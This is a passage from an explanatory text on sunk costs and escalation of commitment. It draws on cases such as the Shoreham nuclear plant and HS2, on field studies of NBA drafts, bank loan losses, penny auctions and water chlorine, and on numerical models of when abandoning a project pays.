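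The company received its construction permit in April 1973, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983). In 1980 LILCO raised its cost forecast by another $600 million to $2.2 billion, and state regulators said they wanted to investigate possible mismanagement. Mazza (1980) reported in the New York *Daily News* that the regulators intended to make the company bear any costs from imprudent decisions. LILCO could hope to recover its other spending from customers, so it had less reason to stop than if its own money had been at stake.

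Local opposition then became as serious a problem as the cost. In 1983 the county legislature voted 15–1 to declare that the area could not be evacuated safely in an accident, according to a reader's letter in Newsday. LILCO finished the plant at about that time but could not get permission to put it into service. According to Time magazine, this was mainly because the surrounding communities opposed it. The plant stood idle for another four and a half years before LILCO agreed in 1988 to sell it to the state for $1.

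The exit from Shoreham was possible partly because opponents had kept the plant from operating, so a finished reactor was worth little to its owner, LILCO. The state had also created the Long Island Power Authority, which began work in January 1987. According to an audit by the New York State Comptroller, the authority could buy LILCO's shares or assets and close the plant. People outside the company could therefore force an exit that its managers did not want.

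The settlement also made it easier for LILCO to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that the company would remain privately owned and receive guaranteed rate increases of 5 per cent a year for three years, or about 16 per cent altogether. Its customers would thus pay for part of the failure. This may have been unfair to them, but without an arrangement of this kind LILCO might have kept the plant longer in the hope of a licence.

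The delay was very expensive. When LILCO announced the project, it must have spent only a small part of the eventual total, and even the 1980 forecast of $2.2 billion was $3.1 billion below the $5.3 billion the plant had cost by 1988. Stopping in 1980 would not have saved all of that difference, because some of it was probably interest on money LILCO had already borrowed. But it would also have saved any of the $2.2 billion that LILCO had not yet spent.

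Abandoning the plant was also expensive. At the time of the 1988 agreement, LILCO expected to pay more than $400 million to decommission it. The company later put the figure at $965 million, according to the state comptroller's audit, though this also includes closure and property costs.

LILCO's managers did not know in 1966 that the plant would end this way, and even in 1980 they could argue that a partly built plant was worth finishing. Their case grew weaker in 1983, when it began to depend on getting a licence despite organised local opposition. This was easy to overlook because a finished plant seemed to need only one more approval, but the plant could not earn anything without it, however little work remained.

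### Starting early to make stopping harder

Some people create sunk costs deliberately, or use existing ones to win an argument. In the 1981 debate on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senators Denton and Sasser similarly argued that ending the project would waste the money already invested. Arkes and Blumer quote Sasser as adding that the project was at a "late stage of development". That could have been a good reason to continue, but only if the expected benefits justified the remaining cost.

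One nuclear executive wanted to have steel and concrete in the ground before opponents could react. He argued that nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project, and that no government would therefore abandon a $200 billion national investment in nuclear power.

Starting a project before it is reviewed can get it finished even if the government ignores sunk costs. Someone who wants the records office's new system regardless of its value only needs to get three of the five steps done before anyone reviews the project. Expected savings of $25,000 will then be enough to justify the remaining two steps.

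Shoreham shows the limits of the strategy. By the time LILCO gave up the plant, it had cost more than twice the executive's $2.5 billion. Its opponents could keep the plant from operating, so they didn't need to persuade the company that the money was gone. Construction makes stopping harder for the people who control a project, but it has much less effect on outsiders who didn't spend the money and can still refuse a permit.

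In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013), Chantal Cantarelli, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examine two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the high-speed line south from Amsterdam. They argue that transport projects are often subject to "lock-in", meaning that the real decision to build comes well before the official one, because politicians have already ruled out the alternatives and would find it hard to withdraw.

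The size of a cost overrun also depends on which date is treated as the decision. Suppose a government in effect commits itself to a railway when the estimate is $1 billion, formally approves it at $1.5 billion and finally pays $1.8 billion. The official overrun is 20 per cent, but the cost has risen by 80 per cent since the government could last easily have said no. Two case studies can't show how often this happens. An early commitment may also be reasonable, since engineers and investors need some assurance before they do expensive preparatory work.

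In 2023 the British government cancelled the northern section of HS2, an especially large high-speed rail project, leaving the line between London and Birmingham. In June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, published James Stewart's review of how the government had managed the project, and told Parliament that trains could not be running by 2033 as planned. The government continued the project and left HS2's new chief executive, Mark Wild, to work out a realistic cost and schedule.

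Continuing may well have been the right decision, because a half-built railway carries no passengers and making abandoned sites safe costs money. But reviewers cannot tell from a plan for finishing whether finishing is better than stopping. They also have to estimate the cost and benefits of stopping.

### How often software projects escalate

Expo and Shoreham became famous because of their costs, so they are poor evidence of how common escalation is. For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information-systems auditors about projects that had escalated and projects that had not. The researchers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of information-system projects escalate to some degree. Respondents rated the escalated projects worse on results, budget and schedule.

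Keil and colleagues then tested which of four theories best distinguished projects that had escalated from those that had not. Measures based on self-justification, prospect theory and agency theory all helped, but the completion effect did best, correctly classifying more than 70 per cent of each group.

The completion measure is useful but far from a reliable warning. If 35 per cent of projects escalate, and the measure correctly classifies 70 per cent of both those that escalate and those that do not, then out of 1,000 projects it would correctly flag 245 and wrongly flag 195. Only about 56 per cent of the flagged projects would actually escalate.

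The auditors were also relying on memory, and someone who remembers a project as a failure may be more likely to remember managers insisting that it was nearly finished. That would make the completion effect look stronger than it was. The auditors may also have counted some projects as escalation when continuing had been reasonable at the time, so the true rate could be below 30 per cent. Still, the result agrees with the experiments in which nearness to completion mattered more than the amount spent. It also suggests that an organisation can continue a project for too long without a political backer or a dishonest manager, perhaps just because the people in charge keep believing it is almost done.

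## What field data show in sport, banking, markets and aviation

Famous failures such as Shoreham can't show how much past spending matters, because nobody knows what the same managers would have done if they had spent less. Researchers therefore study settings with good records of many similar decisions, such as how long to keep bidding in an auction or which basketball players to put on court.

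In all these settings, people usually pay more for things they expect to be better, which makes the effect of past spending hard to isolate. Suppose two offices buy records systems, and the one that paid more also uses its system more. Its staff may be trying to get their money's worth, or the office may have paid more because its staff needed the system more or knew something about it that doesn't appear in any accounts. A convincing study needs differences in past cost that are unrelated to future value, like the discounts that Arkes and Blumer gave to randomly chosen theatregoers.

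### Basketball players and what they cost

Each year, the teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in a draft. A team that picks early gives up the other players it could have chosen and usually pays a higher salary. Once the team has made the pick, these costs are sunk, so a coach who wants to win should play whoever is best.

In 1995 Staw and Hoang tested for a sunk-cost effect among players from the first two rounds of the 1980–1986 NBA drafts. They compared players who had performed similarly in the previous season, and allowed for injuries, trades and the team's record. For each place earlier in the draft, a player got 22.8 more minutes on court in his second season and 13.8 more in his fifth. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013) calculate in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* that this put the first pick 638 minutes ahead of the 29th in the second season,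 when few players get more than 3,000 minutes.

Teams may have had good reasons for this. Scouts notice things that a season's statistics leave out, so a team could reasonably expect an early pick to improve after a poor year. Weak teams also tend to pick early, so their new players face less competition for a place. And fans may buy tickets to see a famous newcomer even if he plays badly.

Camerer and Weber expected the effect to disappear once they allowed for explanations like these. They collected data on 229 players from the 1986–1991 drafts and, using the original method, got almost the same result (22 minutes per place in the second season, falling to 11 in the fifth). The effect remained in the early seasons after they added measures of how good each player's substitutes were and how highly a television analyst had ranked the player before the draft.

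Their most informative test had two stages. They first predicted a player's performance in a given season:

expected performance = a + b × past performance + c × draft place

They then used this prediction to explain playing time:

minutes = d + e × expected performance + f × draft place

If draft place matters only because it helps to predict performance, f should be zero, because the first equation already captures that influence. But each earlier place still added 14 minutes of playing time in the second season. The figure fell to 2 minutes by the fifth season, and was statistically significant only in the second and third. The effect was about half as large as Staw and Hoang had estimated, and did not last as long.

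The remaining effect may not come from sunk costs. Camerer and Weber point out that teams may instead be slow to change their minds, or too optimistic to begin with. The team that most overrates a player is the most likely to draft him, and it would then play him too much even if the pick had cost nothing. Another of their tests gives this explanation some support. A team that trades for a player did not make the original pick and has no reason to defend it, so if sunk costs were the cause, draft position should stop affecting playing time after a trade. They found no clear sign that it did.

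Leeds and colleagues instead used a sudden change in cost between draft rounds. Under the rules in force from 1995, first-round picks received three-year guaranteed contracts at set salaries, while second-round picks had to negotiate and often got no guarantee. The last player picked in the first round and the first player picked in the second should be about equally good, but teams committed much more money to the first-round pick. Comparing cases just on either side of a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

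Leeds and colleagues studied 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005 and found that those picked at the end of the first round got no more playing time than those picked just after it. Where the differences were statistically significant, which was rare, the first-round players played less. The study also found no playing-time advantage at an earlier cut-off, between the "lottery" picks, which go to teams that missed the playoffs, and the rest of the first round. Salaries barely change at that point, but lottery picks attract much more publicity.

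This is good evidence that a guaranteed contract does not by itself give a player much extra time on court. It is weaker evidence against the earlier studies, which measured a gradual effect along the whole draft. A difference of 14 minutes between neighbouring picks, in a season of 3,936 minutes, is far too small for this design to detect. The second-round players in the data were also unusual, because many others never made a team or never played the 500 minutes in a season that the researchers required. Leeds and colleagues reply that measured performance does not jump at the cut-off, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

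The same cut-off produces a different result in American football. Keefer (2017), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League*, found that players picked just inside the first round were paid more than those just outside it, although they were no more productive. A 10 per cent increase in the amount a player counted towards the league's limit on team pay led to 2.7 more games started. *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function* (2024) proposes that managers value early picks for their chance of producing a star rather than for their average performance. This could also explain teams' patience with these picks, since a coach might keep playing a disappointing newcomer to see whether he becomes a star. But this reasoning applies almost equally to the last pick of one round and the first of the next, so it doesn't explain Keefer's result very well.

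The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a study in which the better paid of two equally good players spent slightly more time on court. *Essays on behavioral finance and sports economics*, a doctoral thesis, links higher transfer fees to more playing time in English football's Premier League. However, pay and transfer fees both reflect what a club expects of a player, so neither result can separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of those expectations.

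*Sunk costs in the NBA* (Keefer, 2021) is the best attempt to separate the effect of players' pay from that of their ability. New television contracts sharply raised the NBA's limit on team pay for the 2016–17 season, so players who happened to sign that year got much more than similar players who had signed a year earlier. This windfall raised pay by an average of 81.7 per cent, and the extra pay led to another 1.93 minutes on court per game. That is about 158 minutes over a full season, roughly what a player would gain from a one-standard-deviation improvement in performance. Because the television deal had nothing to do with any individual's ability, this comparison is much more convincing than one based on pay alone. But players who signed in different years might still have differed in other ways, and teams with more to spend may have promised their new signings bigger roles.

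### New bank executives and bad loans

A bank that has lent to a struggling company faces a decision more like the office manager's. It can admit that the company will not repay, or keep treating the loan as sound and perhaps lend more. Banks admit expected losses by setting money aside for them (a provision) and later removing the loan from their books (a write-off).

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected new executives to find it easier to admit that loans had failed, because someone else had approved them. As they predicted, turnover among senior executives was followed by higher loan-loss provisions and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict later turnover, so the banks don't seem to have replaced executives because of losses they had already admitted.

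The banks may still have replaced executives because of losses that everyone could foresee, for instance after a local property slump. Initial preference, which complicates Staw's 1976 experiment, is a problem here too. Camerer and Weber point out that the old executives may honestly have had a higher opinion of the loans than their successors did. The same objection applies to two other field studies they discuss. In one, supervisors rated employees differently depending on whether they had hired them. In the other, entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more than those who had bought them, but founders were presumably unusually optimistic about their businesses from the start.

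A later study, *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019), examined departures that did not depend on performance. Chief executives of India's government-owned banks have to retire at a fixed age, which was 60 in the years studied. The study compared banks going through 79 such changes with similar banks that kept their chief executives in the same quarter. Provisions rose by 8.5 per cent relative to income in the new executive's first quarter. They had not changed in the predecessor's last quarter, so the retiring executives had left the increase to their successors.

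Changing the chief executive therefore does seem to cause banks to recognise more losses. It is less clear whether the predecessors had been escalating. A newcomer might exaggerate losses to make later profits look better, but the extra provisions predicted which banks would have more bad loans, so they contained real information. The newcomers also cut lending by about 7 per cent. Sarkar and colleagues think they did both mainly to protect themselves, because they knew little about what was on the books and did not want to be blamed for a predecessor's mistakes.

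Two findings support this explanation. The fall in lending did not come from ending "evergreen" loans, which keep failing borrowers afloat so that a bank can avoid admitting a loss. Share prices also fell by 1.7 per cent around the newcomer's first results, whereas in earlier studies investors had welcomed banks' honesty about bad loans. The fall in share prices seems to be weaker evidence, since investors could also have sold because they learned that the loans were worse than they had thought. A newcomer can be more honest and also more cautious than the bank's owners would like, and we can't tell from these data how much of the change was an improvement.

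### Bidders who pay for every bid

Online "penny auctions" work like a dollar auction in which every bid costs money. On Swoopo, the largest early site, each bid cost 75 cents, added a little time to a countdown and typically raised the price by a penny. The last bidder when time ran out could buy the item at the final price. Ned Augenblick, an economist at Berkeley, analysed 166,000 of these auctions for *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*.

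Let v be the value of the item, p the current price, c the cost of a bid and h the chance that nobody else will bid afterwards. A bid breaks even when

h × (v − p) = c.

If an item is worth $75 more than its current price, a bid that costs 75 cents to place breaks even when it has a 1 per cent chance of winning. If bidders ignored what they had already spent, that chance would stay close to 1 per cent however long the auction had gone on, because more of them would join in whenever bidding became profitable.

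Swoopo's average profit margin was more than 50 per cent. Even in auctions for cash prizes, of which there were more than 2,000, the company took in an average of 204 per cent of the prize's value, so bidders did not overpay only because they overestimated what the goods were worth.

People who enjoy risk or winning would also overbid, but they should do so from the first bid. Augenblick found that bids started close to break-even and became steadily worse value as the auction went on. Late in an auction, a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average. In the example above, the chance of winning would be about 0.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

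This pattern could arise without any sunk-cost effect if cautious bidders drop out early and the most reckless ones remain. Augenblick therefore used records of 13 million bids to compare the same people across auctions. They were less likely to leave an auction when they had already spent more in it. Money they had recently spent in other auctions made little difference, which counts against the explanation that they were just in the mood to bid. Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, also found that penny-auction bidders became less likely to drop out as they placed more bids.

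Augenblick roughly estimates that a bidder who has spent another dollar behaves as if the item were worth slightly over a dollar more. That would be a very strong effect, and he warns that the estimate may be too high because auctions differ in ways the data don't capture. Comparing the same bidder across auctions doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone who badly wants a particular camera will both spend more on that auction and be slower to leave it.

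The effect of past bids shrank as bidders gained experience and almost vanished among the most experienced, who made small profits on average. Individual bidders' profits also rose as they took part in more auctions, so the improvement did not come only from the worst bidders quitting. But bidders learned slowly, and most had already paid for many bids before they learned anything.

### Cars in Singapore and clean water in Zambia

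Data on driving in Singapore can be used to test whether people use something more because it cost them more, a question that penny auctions leave open. Anyone buying a new car there needs a government licence, and the price of a licence varies widely over time. Ho, Png and Reza (2017), in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World’s Costliest Cars*, estimated that a 10 per cent higher sunk cost led to about 0.5 per cent more driving. Government policy between 2009 and 2013 was associated with an extra 86 kilometres of driving a month, or 5.6 per cent. The high cost of ownership is meant to reduce congestion, and this extra driving would work against that aim.

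Alternatively, high prices may change who buys a car. Someone who would drive only at weekends may decide not to buy when licences become expensive, while someone with a long commute pays anyway. The average new owner then drives more, even though paying more has not led anyone to drive more.

Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, ran a field experiment in Zambia to separate these two effects. Sellers went door to door with a chlorine solution for purifying drinking water. Some households that had agreed to a price then got an unexpected discount, chosen at random. The following example uses made-up prices to show the logic.

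| Household | Price it agreed to | Price it paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| B | 80 cents | 40 cents |
| C | 40 cents | 40 cents |

Households like A and B were equally willing to pay 80 cents, so if A uses more chlorine, it must be because of the price it paid. B and C paid the same price, so if B uses more, it must be because the higher price had screened out people who didn't much want the product.

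The screening effect was substantial. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, use among buyers rose by about 4 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in the price they had agreed to pay. Ashraf and colleagues found "no consistent evidence" that the price buyers actually paid affected use. Charging more therefore directed the chlorine to people who would use it, but did not appear to make them value it more.

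The wording allows for a small effect that the experiment could not measure reliably. A bottle of chlorine is also a minor purchase, and people may care more about wasting the price of a car. But a surprise discount could have mimicked a sunk-cost effect, which makes the null result more persuasive. Camerer and Weber note that such a discount can make people suspect that a product is inferior, and suggest that this might partly explain why the theatregoers who received discounts in Arkes and Blumer's study attended less often. The same suspicion in Zambia would have reduced use among households like B, but Ashraf and colleagues still did not reliably find an effect.

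In Singapore, the researchers could compare only buyers like A with buyers like C. They tried to address this by measuring sunk costs relative to buyers' incomes, and they got similar results with data from Hong Kong. Their model also predicts that the extra driving fades over time, which a lasting difference between keen and reluctant drivers would not explain. These checks help, but the estimated effect is small, and the screening effect in Zambia was about eight times as large for the same percentage change in price. Cars are very different from chlorine, but even a little unmeasured screening could account for most of the extra driving.

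### Flight crews that continue to land

Pilots and accident investigators use the term "plan continuation" for a crew's tendency to keep to its original plan, usually landing at the intended airport, after conditions have changed. It looks like escalation of commitment because the crew has spent hours getting there, the destination is close, and the crew can usually still break off the approach and circle, wait or fly elsewhere.

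On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in a severe thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. Eleven people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for continuing the approach after the storm had reached the airport, and for not making sure that the wing panels that help a plane brake had deployed.

In such a case, pilots may continue because of the effort already spent, but also because of time pressure. The flight had left Dallas more than two hours late, and the pilots were tired and trying to land before the storm arrived. Diverting would have delayed them further. Because that delay was still avoidable, a crew should give it some weight, though far less than the risk of a crash. Hurrying also leaves less time to reconsider. The flight from Dallas had lasted only a little over an hour, so the pressure to finish a long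 day is a more likely explanation than the effort already spent.

Crews may also continue because they have not noticed how much has changed. Weather often gets worse gradually, and the last minutes before landing are among the busiest of a flight. A crew that doesn't realise the wind has passed a safe limit has not decided to persist, so it is not escalating in the sense used here. Failure to notice was at most part of the problem at Little Rock, because the pilots knew about the storm and talked about it on the way in.

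Researchers can't reliably separate these causes using accident reports, but they could in a flight simulator. To isolate sunk effort, they could give crews the same weather, fuel and distance to the runway after either a one-hour or a six-hour flight, while keeping fatigue as similar as possible. They could vary time pressure by telling some crews that they were running late. They could also pause the simulation and ask crews to describe the weather, to check whether they had noticed the change. Without such comparisons, plan continuation is good evidence that skilled people persist with plans for too long, but it only weakly supports the claim that past investment is the reason.

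### Which decisions show the effect

Outside the laboratory, the sunk-cost effect is clearest among inexperienced bidders in penny auctions, who have just spent money and must immediately decide whether to spend more. It also seems to influence how professional teams use expensive players, but the evidence is mixed, and early draft picks lose most of their advantage after about three seasons. Whether the effect holds for cars is doubtful, and it did not appear reliably when households in Zambia decided whether to use a cheap product they had already bought.

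Most of the cases above are utilization decisions, whereas the records office has an unfinished project. The closest case is probably a bank deciding what to do about a struggling borrower. Bank executives do appear slower than their successors to recognise losses, but optimism about their own loans could explain this just as well as reluctance to waste the money already lent.

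## How an unused exit becomes a lost exit

Past spending can change how bad things have to get before anyone undoes a step, even though it does not change what undoing the step costs. The simple model below illustrates this with invented numbers, not estimates of how real managers behave.

### A threshold that rises with spending

Let G be the gain from stopping before the exit cost, which is the remaining cost the office avoids minus the benefit it gives up (C − B in the earlier notation). The economists' rule is to go back if G is larger than the exit cost X. A manager who also gives some weight w to the sum already spent, S, goes back only if

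G > X + wS.

Suppose each step of the migration costs 10, undoing the work costs 2 no matter how many steps are complete, and w is 0.3. (These figures replace the contractor's quotes to keep the arithmetic simple.) At some point the manager learns that stopping would bring a gain of 12. The decision then depends on when the manager learns this.

| Steps completed | Exit cost | Weight on money spent | Gain needed to go back | Decision if the gain is 12 |
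|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Go back |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Go back |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 | Go back |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | Don't go back |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 17 | Don't go back |

After four steps, going back would still cost only 2 and would leave the office 10 better off. The backups and the cancellation clause haven't changed, so the system is as reversible as it was after the first step. But nobody reverses it, and in practice it has become irreversible.

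The table keeps the gain fixed at 12 to isolate the effect of past spending, although in a real migration the gain usually shrinks as less work remains.

The turning point also depends heavily on w. With a weight of 0.1, the manager would go back even after five steps, but with a weight of 0.6, only after the first step. The field evidence doesn't settle which weight is more realistic. Augenblick's rough estimate for penny auctions corresponds to a weight slightly above 1, which he thought might be too high. The households in Zambia showed little sign of any weight.

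### Delay that raises the exit cost

Exits rarely stay this easy. Suppose the office has completed all five steps when it learns that it would gain 12 by going back, but the manager leaves the new system running. Over the next nine months, the office sells the old servers, and the two people who knew how to run them find other jobs.

| Months since the news | Weight on money spent | Exit cost | Gain this manager needs | Gain a newcomer needs |
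|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 13 | 28 | 13 |

The newcomer in the last column ignores past spending and would go back at any time in the first six months, though the benefit to the office of going back falls from 10 to 3 over that period. After nine months even the newcomer would keep the new system, because going back would cost 13 to gain 12.

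The weight on past spending stayed at 15 throughout. It made the old servers harder to replace only indirectly, by making the manager wait, and the wait made the exit too expensive. In the first months, a new manager or a change of mind would have been enough to recover the exit, but after nine months neither would help. An auditor who looked at the decision only at that point would find it correct and might not notice that the office had lost anything.

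*A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) treats exit costs, which arise only if a project stops, as a separate influence on whether people recommit to it. Sleesman, who led the 2012 meta-analysis on escalation, gave California's planned high-speed railway as an example of escalation in an interview with Delaware Public Media. The railway's projected cost had more than tripled since voters approved it, but people had already had to move, businesses had relocated and thousands of construction workers had started, so, he said, "you can't stop now really". The railway has both sunk costs and exit costs. The families' moves are mostly a sunk cost, since cancelling the railway would not give them their old homes back. The workers' lost wages until they found other jobs would be an exit cost, as would paying off the construction contracts.

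### What an option to abandon is worth

Economists call the ability to stop a failing project an "option to abandon." They value it by how much it improves the project's average result.

Suppose a project has an equal chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, and stopping in the bad case limits the loss to 10.

| How often people stop in the bad case | Average result in the bad case | Average value of the project |
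|---|---|---|
| Always | −10 | 45 |
| 40% of the time | −40 | 30 |
| Never | −60 | 20 |

The project is worth 20 + 25u, where u is the chance that someone uses the exit when they should. The exit adds 25 if people always use it when they should, but only 10 if they do so 40 per cent of the time. In the second case, a planner who describes the project as fully reversible and values it at 45 overvalues it by 15.

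That can change the decision. If a safe alternative is worth 35, the project is the better choice only if u is above 60 per cent. If success paid 40 instead of 100, someone who assumed the exit would always be used would value the project at 15, but it would be worth nothing if u were 40 per cent.

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* explains that the option to disinvest generally raises a firm's incentive to invest. This makes sense for a firm that will use the option, but a firm that won't may be worse off for having it, because the option can lead it to accept a project it would otherwise have refused.

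Something similar seems to happen to people who take financial risks. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage who traded mainly on exchange rates. For every new position, the brokerage made them set a loss and a gain at which it would automatically close the position. Traders could change both limits afterwards.

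Forty-six per cent of traders usually began by planning to accept a smaller loss than the gain they were aiming for, while 32 per cent usually did the opposite. But once a position was losing money, traders' most common response was to move the loss limit further away. When the median position opened, its gain limit was 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit, after allowing for borrowed money. By the time the median position closed, its loss limit was 5.5 points larger than its gain limit.

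Traders may sometimes have had good reasons to expect a recovery, so the researchers also ran experiments in which everyone knew the odds. In the main one, 295 people could bet 50 cents at a time, with an even chance of doubling or losing the money. One group could bet only once. A second could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked, and a third could do the same but had to set binding limits on their gains and losses first.

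Of those who set binding limits and chose to bet, 84 per cent set a lower limit for losses than for gains. But people who could decide as they went along were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Some people apparently anticipated this, since the share willing to start betting was 13 points higher when they could bind themselves to a plan.

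In another version, people set limits but could override them. Most overrode them, yet they were as willing to start betting as people whose limits were binding. They seem to have made the planner's mistake in the example above, valuing an exit they would not use as highly as one they would be forced to use. Heimer and colleagues conclude that such limits can make people worse off by encouraging them to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

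The bets were fair, so continuing after a loss did not reduce anyone's average earnings, but it exposed people to occasional large losses that they had planned to avoid. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people misjudge whether they will stop, but not of how much money this costs in a failing project. They also don't show that people continued because of sunk costs. Heimer and colleagues favour an explanation based on prospect theory, in which the small chance of a big win attracts people at the start and the wish to break even keeps them betting after a loss.

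### More reviews by the same person

An organisation that worries about this might add more reviews. Suppose the manager has a 40 per cent chance of stopping a failing project at each of three reviews, and each review is like a fresh toss of a coin. The chance of stopping at one of them is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, and the project in the example is worth almost 40 instead of 30. (This generously assumes that stopping at the third review limits the loss as well as stopping at the first.)

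But the 40 per cent could also mean that four managers in ten would stop at any of the reviews and the other six would stop at none. In that case the second and third reviews add nothing, and the project is still worth 30. Reviews by one person with the same motive and the same facts are probably closer to this case than to the coin. In the threshold model they can even do harm, because the gain the manager needs rises by 3 each time the office pays for another step between reviews.

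The falling continuation rates in the repeated radar plane experiment suggest that more bad news persuades some people to stop. Simply asking someone to think again seems to do less, at least in an experiment by Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), reported in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*. They gave 106 people, nearly all psychology students, €15 and half an hour to buy materials and build something that would protect a raw egg from a three-metre fall. Participants could keep any unspent money only if the egg survived.

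Just before the drop, participants could swap their construction for another at no cost. The researchers told them the alternative would perform better than the average homemade one, but 92 of the 106 kept their own. On average, these 92 put their chance of success at 56 per cent with their own construction and 64 per cent with the alternative, so most of them were not simply overconfident.

About half of the participants were first asked what a new project leader, who had worked on neither construction, should do. Of these 52 people, 45 recommended the alternative. But when they then chose for themselves, 45 of the 52 kept their own construction, almost the same proportion as among people who had not been asked for advice.

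The mistake cost about 40 cents, which is what a difference of eight percentage points is worth with around €5 at stake. Those who kept their construction also tended to say they wanted to find out whether it worked. Satisfying that curiosity is a future benefit, and some of them may have thought it was worth 40 cents.

The result also only partly fits the threshold model. Domeier and colleagues found no relationship between how much people had spent on materials and whether they switched. A fixed reluctance to give up one's own work would explain this better than one that grows with each euro spent. If the office manager has this fixed reluctance, the exit is hard to use from the first step and does not get harder to use as the bill grows.

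### Good reasons to continue

The model treats any attention to past spending as a mistake. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that paying attention to it is rational in many situations, because past spending can provide information, affect reputations, or leave people with less money and time.

One of these reasons, information, can work in either direction. In the earlier example of a system that might not be repairable, each failed attempt made the next one less promising. In a search, each failed attempt makes the next one more promising. Suppose a lost file is equally likely to be in any of ten boxes. The first box has a 10 per cent chance of containing it, but after eight empty boxes the next one has a 50 per cent chance, so someone who has searched eight boxes has a much better reason to open another than someone who has searched none. If there is only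 an even chance that the file is in any of the boxes, the improvement is much smaller, from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. A record of failed attempts can therefore justify persistence or count against it, depending on how likely it is that the thing can be found at all.

Limited money can justify persistence too. Suppose the office had $100,000 for a new system and has spent $40,000 of it when a better one comes on the market for $80,000. Its full budget would have covered the better system, but with the remaining $60,000 it can only finish the first one or go back to its old system. A deadline can have the same effect if there is no time left to start again. Reputation may also matter if suppliers offer better terms to an office known for finishing what it starts.

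The economists' rule already allows for all of this, but an observer who sees a manager respond to past spending can't assume that the manager is biased.

Forgetting may be another reason. People who no longer remember why they began a project may still know what they paid for it, and a high price suggests that they once expected a lot from it. *Mnemonomics* (2011) develops this idea and tests it in an experiment. A higher initial cost made participants more willing to continue when the experiment limited their memory, but less willing when it didn't. This could explain why a successor with no notes from the previous manager gives weight to the size of the bill. The bill is less useful to the office manager, who has a current estimate of the savings and doesn't need to infer one.

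A manager may also have good reason to wait. Suppose the new system will cost the office 10 more than it brings in this year. The supplier will then release an update that is equally likely to make the system worth 40 to the office or to leave the office with further losses of 60. The office can switch back to the old system for 2, now or next year, but it can't return to the new one after that.

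| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Go back now | −2 |
| Wait, and go back if the update fails | 9 |
| Wait, and go back in only 40% of the cases in which it fails | −8.4 |
| Wait, and never go back | −20 |

Committing permanently to the new system and going back today would both be mistakes. Keeping the new system for now loses 10 but reveals whether the update works, and that information is worth more than 10. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why firms often stay in business for long periods despite operating losses. He argues that a great deal of inertia is optimal when people make decisions over time under uncertainty.

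This seriously challenges much of the evidence for escalation outside the laboratory. If a company keeps a loss-making factory open for two years, its accounts show the same losses whether it is escalating or waiting for prices to recover because reopening the factory would be expensive.

However, waiting is valuable only to someone who will act on what they learn. In the example, waiting is better than going back now only if the manager would go back in more than about 62 per cent of the cases in which the update fails. A manager who would do so in 40 per cent of those cases should go back now, even though a more reliable manager with the same forecasts should wait. Even the reliable manager should not wait if the delay would raise the cost of going back from 2 to more than 24.

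### Stopping too soon

People also sometimes abandon projects they ought to finish. In 1995 the psychologist Chip Heath reported that people set mental budgets for projects and tend to stop once they have spent them, even when spending a little more would be worthwhile. Suppose the office budgeted $100,000 for the migration, but overruns have used up the money after four steps. The last step would cost $20,000 and save $60,000. A manager who refuses to exceed the budget gives up a net gain of $40,000 and would also have to pay for going back. Past spending has influenced this manager as a reason to stop, which corresponds to a negative w in the threshold model.

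The poker research in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points to both tendencies. In its first experiment, 51 people could pay up to five times in each hand to reveal cards. In half of the hands, the computer had already made between one and four of the payments for them. At the same probability of losing, players were more likely to quit late in a hand than early, when they had less invested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if past spending made people persist, but each card also cost twice as much as the one before, which may be why they quit. Players who had made the payments themselves were more likely to continue than those who had inherited them, and this gap was larger after several payments than after one.

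Quick exits can also be rational. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm whose research might lead to an innovation. As the prospects decline, the firm can do best by abandoning the research early, sometimes even while it still expects a profit. Waiting is therefore not always the best choice under real-options theory, the branch of economics behind these arguments.

Stopping too readily can waste an exit as thoroughly as never using it. In the earlier example, a project either gains 100 or loses 60, and stopping it loses 10. If people always stop in the bad case but also panic and stop in half of the good cases, the project's average value falls from 45 to 17.5, which is less than the 20 it would be worth with no exit. An organisation that measured its success by how many projects it cancelled could easily make this mistake.

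### Telling patience from escalation

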